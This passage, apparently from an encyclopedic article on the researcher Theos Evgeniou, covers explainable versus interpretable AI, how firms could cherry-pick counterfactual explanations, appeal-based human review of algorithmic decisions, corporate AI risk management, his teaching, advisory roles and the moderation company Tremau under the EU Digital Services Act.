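A hospital with data in tables should therefore try an interpretable model before assuming that it needs an opaque one. The result does not extend to X-rays or genetic sequences, where Babic and colleagues expected interpretable models to lose the most accuracy. In the same experiment, simple models were trained to imitate the best opaque model. Such imitations may not explain it reliably, but they predicted slightly better, on average, than simple models trained on the original data, perhaps because the opaque model had filtered out some of the noise.

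### Choosing a convenient explanation

An explanation can also mislead on purpose. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, studied counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to be different for the decision to change. They took one applicant from an Australian credit data set whom a model had refused a loan, and ran ten explanation methods on the case. One method found no answer. The others disagreed widely, as this selection shows:

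| Method | What would have to change for the applicant to get the loan |
|---|---|
| SEDC | Bank account |
| DiCE | Other investments |
| CBR | Bank account and time at current residence |
| NICE, set to change few features | Time at residence, job status, time in employment and savings |
| WIT | All 14 features, including sex and age |

Each of these explanations is technically correct, since the model would have approved the altered applicant. A bank that discriminates by sex could therefore, without lying, pick an explanation that leaves sex out. Some methods make this very easy. DiCE, for example, lets its user list the features that may appear in an explanation, so a bank can leave sex off the list. Other methods are partly random, so a bank could rerun them until they produced an explanation it liked.

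The table covers a single applicant, and the authors described what banks, hospitals and platforms might do without showing that any had done it. They wanted governments to set standards for which method to use, and independent auditors to check. Until then, they said, companies should at least disclose their method and its settings. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines how to detect when a company cherry-picks its explanations.

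### Replies from defenders of explainable AI

Science Media Center's *Explainable AI in der Medizin* carried responses to the 2021 article from several German-speaking researchers. Peter Dabrock, a former chair of the German Ethics Council, accused the four of inventing a straw man, because research in the field does not divide so sharply into interpretable and explainable AI. Dabrock's solution was to treat the software as part of a social and technical system, which is close to what the four had argued in 2020. Andreas Holzinger of the Medical University of Graz argued that doctors will not trust a system whose errors nobody can trace, because they can be personally liable for a decision.

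The computer scientist Ute Schmid agreed that after-the-fact explanations can create unjustified trust. But Schmid's group combines explanations with interpretable models. Its programs might highlight a tumour, describe the size and position that led to the classification, and show a similar case that belongs to a different class. An expert can then correct the program's reasoning as well as its answer.

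Another defence gives explanations a more modest purpose. In *The AI/ML Wars*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2022) supported the call for clinical trials but suggested that explanation methods could help people audit a model and contest its decisions. An auditor looking for faults does not need a complete account of the model. If an explanation suggests that a program relies on the hospital ward, the auditor can change the ward in the input and see whether the prediction changes.

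Evgeniou's later work is closer to this position than the 2021 article was. The paper on algorithmovigilance recommends after-the-fact explanations for investigating programs already in use. He has also worked with Martens and others on using language models to turn technical explanations into readable stories. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025), which has Evgeniou among its 17 authors, calls explainable AI "vital" but lists ways it can do harm. In one example, about waste, a card company that spends a cent explaining each of 100 million daily transactions would pay a million dollars a day, mostly to tell customers why it had not suspected them of fraud.

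### Human on appeal

Many organisations try to make AI decisions safer by having a person check every one. This is expensive, and it can make the decisions worse, since people are often less consistent than algorithms. In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) proposed that the algorithm decide first and a person review the decision only if someone affected asks. The other authors were Gerke, Evgeniou and two INSEAD colleagues, Qiong Xia and Klaus Wertenbroch.

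Their example is the allocation of donated kidneys. An algorithm may sensibly take into account the distance between donor and recipient. But Hawaii is so far from the mainland that organs take unusually long to arrive, and a reviewer might decide that a patient there deserves a different result. Psychologists call such a fact a "broken-leg cue", after an example from Paul Meehl. A formula may correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows the professor has just broken a leg will predict better.

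Evgeniou and his co-authors borrowed the rules for these reviews from the US courts, where an appeals court defers to the trial judge on some questions and decides others afresh. In a dispute over whether a spot on an X-ray needs attention, the algorithm may be more accurate than the reviewer, who should overrule it only for a clear error. If the dispute is about fairness, the reviewer should decide the question afresh.

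Reviewers may also need to look at many cases together. US health systems used an algorithm that estimated patients' medical needs from their past costs. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, it recommended less help for them. A team that reviewed hundreds of appeals might have noticed this pattern, which a single appeal would probably not have revealed.

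Appeals help only the people who make them. Suppose an algorithm makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong, and each review takes ten minutes. Reviewing every decision would take about 1,670 hours. If 3% of people appeal, the reviews take 50 hours, but 200 errors remain even if every appeal is justified. The people who appeal are also likely to be better educated and better off. Cohen and his co-authors suggested providing free assistants, similar to public defenders, or even paying people who win. They also considered fees to discourage frivolous appeals, but these would deter some of the people the assistants are meant to help.

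Some errors would never reach a reviewer, because a patient whom a program wrongly declares healthy has no reason to complain. Patients also need to know why a decision went against them before they can argue that it was wrong, which is another reason to use interpretable models to allocate dialysis machines or kidneys.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that there was little direct evidence comparing ways of involving people, and hoped to encourage some. In an experiment from the same year, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues gave 267 people a story about an automated loan decision. Participants thought the procedure fairer when the applicant could contest the result, but human oversight made no detectable difference. This supports the claim that appeals make people feel better treated, but the experiment didn't test whether appeals correct more errors than routine checking, which matters more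 in medicine.

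## Managing AI risk in companies and on online platforms

A hospital that buys a diagnostic program can rely partly on the FDA's review, but most companies that use AI for hiring, lending or pricing have no regulator to check the program first, so their managers have to judge the risks themselves. Since about 2020 Evgeniou has written for these managers, mostly in *Harvard Business Review* and on INSEAD Knowledge, the school's website for general readers. He also teaches them, and in 2021 he co-founded a company that sells software to some of them.

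### Executive programmes and teaching cases

Evgeniou directs an online programme for executives and other decision-makers in any industry. According to INSEAD's *Transforming Your Business with AI* page, it runs for five weeks and takes four to six hours a week, plus up to two hours for a project at the participant's company. The first two weeks cover strategy, organisation and governance. The third explains how generative AI works and how to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. The fourth covers trade-offs between accuracy, interpretability, fairness and privacy, and the fifth covers the effects of AI on skills and management. Participants develop their projects week by week, then each participant reviews four others' projects. The March 2027 session costs €2,100.

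The other programme, *AI for Business*, is a five-day course on campus that teaches senior executives about machine learning and its weaknesses in non-technical terms, and how to work with data scientists. Evgeniou is one of three directors, with Ville Satopaa, a statistician, and Phanish Puranam, the professor of strategy who founded the programme. INSEAD scheduled sessions in Singapore for November 2026 (S$16,600) and in Fontainebleau for April 2027 (€11,600).

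Evgeniou's two prize-winning teaching cases, on Kent County Council and Veropoulos Spar, predate his work on AI risk. Both deal with introducing a new information system, and his first advice to managers about AI concerns the same kind of change.

### Introducing AI to employees

In *A Better Way to Onboard AI*, Babic, Daniel Chen, Evgeniou and Fayard (2020) start from a survey of 3,000 managers in eight countries. Most of the managers thought AI a valuable tool, but they also feared that it would take their jobs. The article advises companies to introduce AI as they would a new employee, with simple work first and more responsibility later. As NYU Tandon (2020), Fayard's university at the time, summarised it, the process has four phases:

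1. The AI does basic, time-consuming tasks such as sorting data.
2. It learns to predict what a particular employee would decide, and points out when the employee is about to depart from past practice. A loan officer who usually approves applicants with steady incomes might get a warning before rejecting one.
3. It acts as a coach. The employee reviews past decisions with it and can question its recommendations.
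4. People and AI work as partners, and both continue to improve.

The last phase draws on the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on ships. Sailors worked out the ship's position together, using charts and instruments, and Hutchins treated the crew and its tools as one thinking system.

A weakness of the second phase is that a consistent decision may still be a bad one. If the loan officer has always been too hard on self-employed applicants, a program trained on those decisions will flag the first fair one as inconsistent. The warning is useful only if the officer then checks whether the new decision or the old ones were wrong.

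The authors based the phases on research and consulting, including studies of earlier information systems. This is weaker evidence than a trial comparing companies that did and did not follow the sequence. Chatbots have also made the sequence harder to enforce, since an employee can give a chatbot a difficult task on the first day.

### Machine learning as a business risk

Evgeniou, Babic, Cohen and Gerke extended their medical work to companies in general in *When Machine Learning Goes Off the Rails* (2021). They first explained why machine-learning systems go wrong even when everyone has been careful. The systems base their decisions on probabilities, so some will be mistaken. A lending program that is right 99% of the time still makes 10,000 mistakes in a million applications. Conditions may also change after launch, as they do in hospitals. And a system is usually one part of a larger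 product, which makes it hard to tell whether a failure came from the algorithm, the data or a supplier's component.

The four warned that accidents and unlawful decisions can happen without anyone being negligent, according to Monitaur's *Article Summary* (2021). Courts often decide who pays for an accident by asking who was careless, so a company may not know in advance what it could be liable for.

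The article advises companies to borrow a regulator's methods. Before launch, a company should test a system on the kinds of people it will affect. Business Digest highlights the example of skin-lesion images that take no account of skin colour, which could make a program unreliable for minority patients. The company then has to decide whether to lock the algorithm or let it learn from new data. Either way, it should keep monitoring the results, and managers should think of the system as a living thing that needs supervision rather than a finished machine.

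### Preparing for regulation

*AI Regulation Is Coming* (2021), which Evgeniou wrote with François Candelon, Rodolphe Charme di Carlo and Midas De Bondt, covers the rules companies could expect from governments. At the time, Candelon led the BCG Henderson Institute, the consulting firm's think tank. That September, Candelon and Evgeniou (2021) summarised the argument for *Fortune* in *With A.I., business leaders must prioritize safety over speed*. They asked managers to decide how far to let a system learn, how to make sure it is fair, and how much of its reasoning they must be able to explain.

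Their main example of unfairness is the Apple Card. In November 2019 a Danish customer complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, though they had given the same financial information and her credit score was higher. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar difference. New York's financial regulator investigated and found no sex discrimination, but according to the column, Apple had by then quietly raised the wives' limits.

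The column's suggestion that the problem may have affected tens of thousands of women is a guess based on the number of cardholders, and the regulator's finding does not support it. The case is better evidence that a company can obey the law and still damage its reputation, because nobody could readily justify the results to customers. It also illustrates the risk of relying on suppliers. Goldman Sachs, the issuing bank, made the credit decisions, but Apple received much of the blame.

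Candelon and Evgeniou used Ant Financial, the Chinese lender linked to Alibaba, to illustrate the difficulty of explaining AI decisions. It computed credit ratings from thousands of inputs and approved loans within minutes, but even regulators would have struggled to understand how it reached its decisions. Candelon and Evgeniou expected such a company to have trouble in countries that demand explanations. A multinational might therefore need different versions of a system for different markets, each trained on local data and monitored separately. This would raise costs and reduce the advantage of size. They thought companies that managed the risks well could gain an advantage over competitors, and cited a survey in which up to 60% of executives said their organisations had turned down an AI supplier over concerns about responsibility.

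Evgeniou's advice on models that are easy to explain has changed. In the 2021 column, he told managers that these models are usually less accurate. A year later, he and his colleagues found only a small gap in accuracy on most of the 90 data sets they tested. In an article with Candelon and Martens on INSEAD Knowledge, he now advises companies to consider carefully before giving up simpler models.

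### Lessons from banks and from OpenAI

Rules inside a company work only if someone has the authority to enforce them. Evgeniou has written several articles on governance with Ludo Van der Heyden, an INSEAD colleague. *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech*, which they wrote with three co-authors, including Candelon, recommends that technology companies learn from risk management in finance. A risk is systemic when one failure can spread through many organisations. In 2008, many banks held similar mortgage securities and lost money together. Companies that build on the same AI model could likewise fail at the same time.

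Bank supervisors have since made stress tests routine. These tests estimate how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and check that it has enough capital to survive. The method is harder to apply to AI, because a bank can use decades of default records to estimate its losses in money, while nobody has comparable records of the harm a new chatbot might do. Some of the financial sector's lessons are also about what to avoid, given its failures in 2008.

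Evgeniou found a more dramatic example in OpenAI. A non-profit board controlled the company and was supposed to put its mission of benefiting humanity ahead of investors' returns. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors were leaving. Many commentators described the crisis as a fight between "doomers", who fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and "accelerationists", who want to develop it as fast as possible.

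In *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, Evgeniou, Van der Heyden and Yann Lechelle argued that effective governance could save doomers and accelerationists "from themselves", along with altruists and techno-capitalists. They did not side with either camp. On this view, a company needs a board that can handle such disagreements whichever side is right about AI.

Good procedures might well have prevented a sudden dismissal that the board could not sustain, but they do not determine whether directors should release a model that half of them consider dangerous. Evgeniou and Van der Heyden argued in another article that technology regulation will fail without shared values and goals, and a board whose members disagree about the company's purpose faces the same difficulty.

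### Does AI at work erode critical thinking?

In their 2026 articles, Evgeniou, Fayard and Melchior Tamisier-Fayard turned from how companies control AI to how it affects their employees. They worry about cognitive offloading, which means handing mental effort to an outside tool. Using a shopping list is harmless, but Tamisier-Fayard and colleagues argue that people who habitually offload complex work lose expertise and judgement, and that their ideas become more alike. Companies that value employees who challenge assumptions may therefore be weakening that ability.

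Their second concern is that expertise loses its context. They write that an AI system can pass a bar exam without understanding a particular case or the people in the justice system, so a lawyer who relies on it may misread evidence. They believe that only people with intuition and lived experience can recognise some of this context. The argument about offloading does not depend on that belief. Even if AI became better than most lawyers at reading a case, someone would still have to catch its errors, and lawyers who had handed over the work would have less practice at that.

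The third concern is that companies that cut entry-level jobs may later run short of middle managers who understand the business. This partly conflicts with the 2020 advice to start AI on basic tasks such as sorting data, since junior employees have often learned a business by doing such tasks.

The evidence varies with the claim:

- **Fewer junior jobs.** The authors cite *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford paper based on payroll records. It found that employment of workers in their early twenties had fallen relative to that of older colleagues in the occupations most exposed to AI. This supports the premise about hiring, but the paper did not measure anyone's judgement.
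- **More need for expertise.** Research by INSEAD and the technology company NTT DATA suggests that relying on AI increases the need for people who can check its output. It does not follow that those people are losing the ability.
- **Weaker critical thinking.** Outside the article, University of Sydney's *How AI steals our thinking* describes a Swiss study in which frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young. A correlation cannot show which came first, and people who dislike hard thinking may simply use AI more.

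In *AI Changes the Learner. But Do We Know How?*, Illingworth and Austin (2026) conclude that no study has yet shown a lasting effect of AI on a learner's judgement. To detect such an effect, researchers would need to follow similar people who do and don't use AI for months, then test them all without it.

A field experiment described in Fortune (2026) supports the narrower claim that AI's effect on skill depends on how people use it. Researchers analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges between GPT-4 and 244 consultants working on a business problem. Some consultants worked back and forth with the AI throughout, some kept control and used it for selected parts, and others handed it the whole job. The effects on skill differed among the three groups. One exercise cannot show a lasting decline in skill, but the result fits the advice of Tamisier-Fayard, Evgeniou and Fayard to change how employees use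 AI instead of keeping it from them.

### Advisory roles

Evgeniou has also advised organisations that influence policy. The best documented of these roles is in the Network of Experts on AI of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to the OECD's terms of reference, members are volunteers who advise on its AI work but do not represent the OECD and cannot issue guidance for it. The minimum commitment is about two and a half hours a month.

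Evgeniou's contribution is hard to establish. His OECD profile shows no publications under his name, and the network keeps its discussions confidential and normally publishes summaries without naming speakers.

He has probably left. Membership lasts a year at a time, and INSEAD's faculty page lists the role as a past position. His biography for *AI for Business* says he "has been" a member, which could mean past or current membership, since the same sentence also describes him as a co-founder of Tremau. His undated OECD profile still lists him as a member, and no source gives a departure date.

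The World Economic Forum's *Theos Evgeniou* page lists him as an academic partner on AI. He was an adviser to the BCG Henderson Institute and wrote articles for it, several with Candelon. One article advises companies to test AI models against their own business goals instead of picking the model that leads the public benchmarks.

### Tremau and the Digital Services Act

Tremau works in trust and safety, the effort by online platforms to find and act on illegal or harmful content and conduct. Evgeniou founded it in 2021 with three INSEAD alumni: Louis-Victor de Franssu, Pal Boza and Jean-Eudes Leroy. Its main product, Nima, is software for content moderators. It collects users' reports and alerts from detection programs, sends each case to an automatic rule or a human moderator, and records the decision.

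Much of the demand for such software comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to online services generally since February 2024. As the law firm Metaverse Law explains, it covers services offered to people in the EU wherever the company is based, and a service's duties depend on what it technically does. The duties for moderation build up by level:

| Type of service | Main duties |
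|---|---|
| Hosting services, such as web hosts | Let anyone report illegal content; give users reasons for removing what they posted |
| Online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces | The above, plus handle complaints about decisions, give priority to reports from approved organisations, and send the reasons for removals to a public EU database |
| Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million EU users | The duties for their type of service, plus assess and reduce systemic risks every year, and pay for an independent audit |

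Small companies are exempt from many of these duties. For the rest, fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

When someone reports a marketplace listing for counterfeit medicine, the marketplace must acknowledge the report, decide on it and tell that person the decision. If it removes the listing, it must tell the seller why, including whether software made the decision, and give the seller at least six months to complain. It must also count the case in its published report on moderation. Moderators could handle ten cases a week with email and spreadsheets, but not thousands a day.

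The law lets software make the first decision, but a platform may not settle a complaint by automated means alone. This is close to the "human on appeal" design that Evgeniou and his colleagues proposed in 2023, and shares its limitation that a seller who never complains gets no human review. In an INSEAD Knowledge article with J. Dunn and A. Hunsberger, he argued that generative AI can help platforms defend against online harm if they also manage the risks it creates.

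Tremau raised €3 million in 2025, a modest sum for a software company. INSEAD's late-2026 biography of Evgeniou lists him as a co-founder and Tremau as an active business. The undated BCG profile lists him as "co-founder and CIO", which can mean chief information officer or chief innovation officer. He may no longer have a management post, and neither biography shows whether he owns shares.

### A commercial interest in regulation

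Tremau makes money when companies have to comply with digital regulation, and Evgeniou writes about why such regulation is coming and how companies should prepare. The overlap is clearest in *Implementing Ai Principles*, a working paper from February 2021. Boza and Evgeniou (2021) reviewed how organisations could put principles for responsible AI into practice and concluded that suitable tools still had to be identified and developed. They founded Tremau that same year. The paper's listing on SSRN, a site for working papers, gives only their INSEAD affiliations.

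The *Fortune* column that September said companies would need processes to monitor and test their AI. Its author note gives Candelon's position at BCG, which sells advice on such matters, but describes Evgeniou only as an INSEAD professor. The note may have left out a relevant interest, depending on when in 2021 the founders started Tremau. Later profiles by INSEAD, the OECD and the World Economic Forum name the company, so he has not hidden the connection.

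There are good reasons not to read his views as a sales pitch. He called for continuous monitoring of medical algorithms in 2019, before Tremau existed, and Nima moderates online content, which has little to do with medical devices. His advice to prefer simple models where they are accurate enough would, if anything, reduce demand for compliance tools. But his articles on platform regulation or responsible AI should themselves disclose his interest in Tremau. Under its terms, the OECD similarly asks experts to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest and to report one to its staff immediately.
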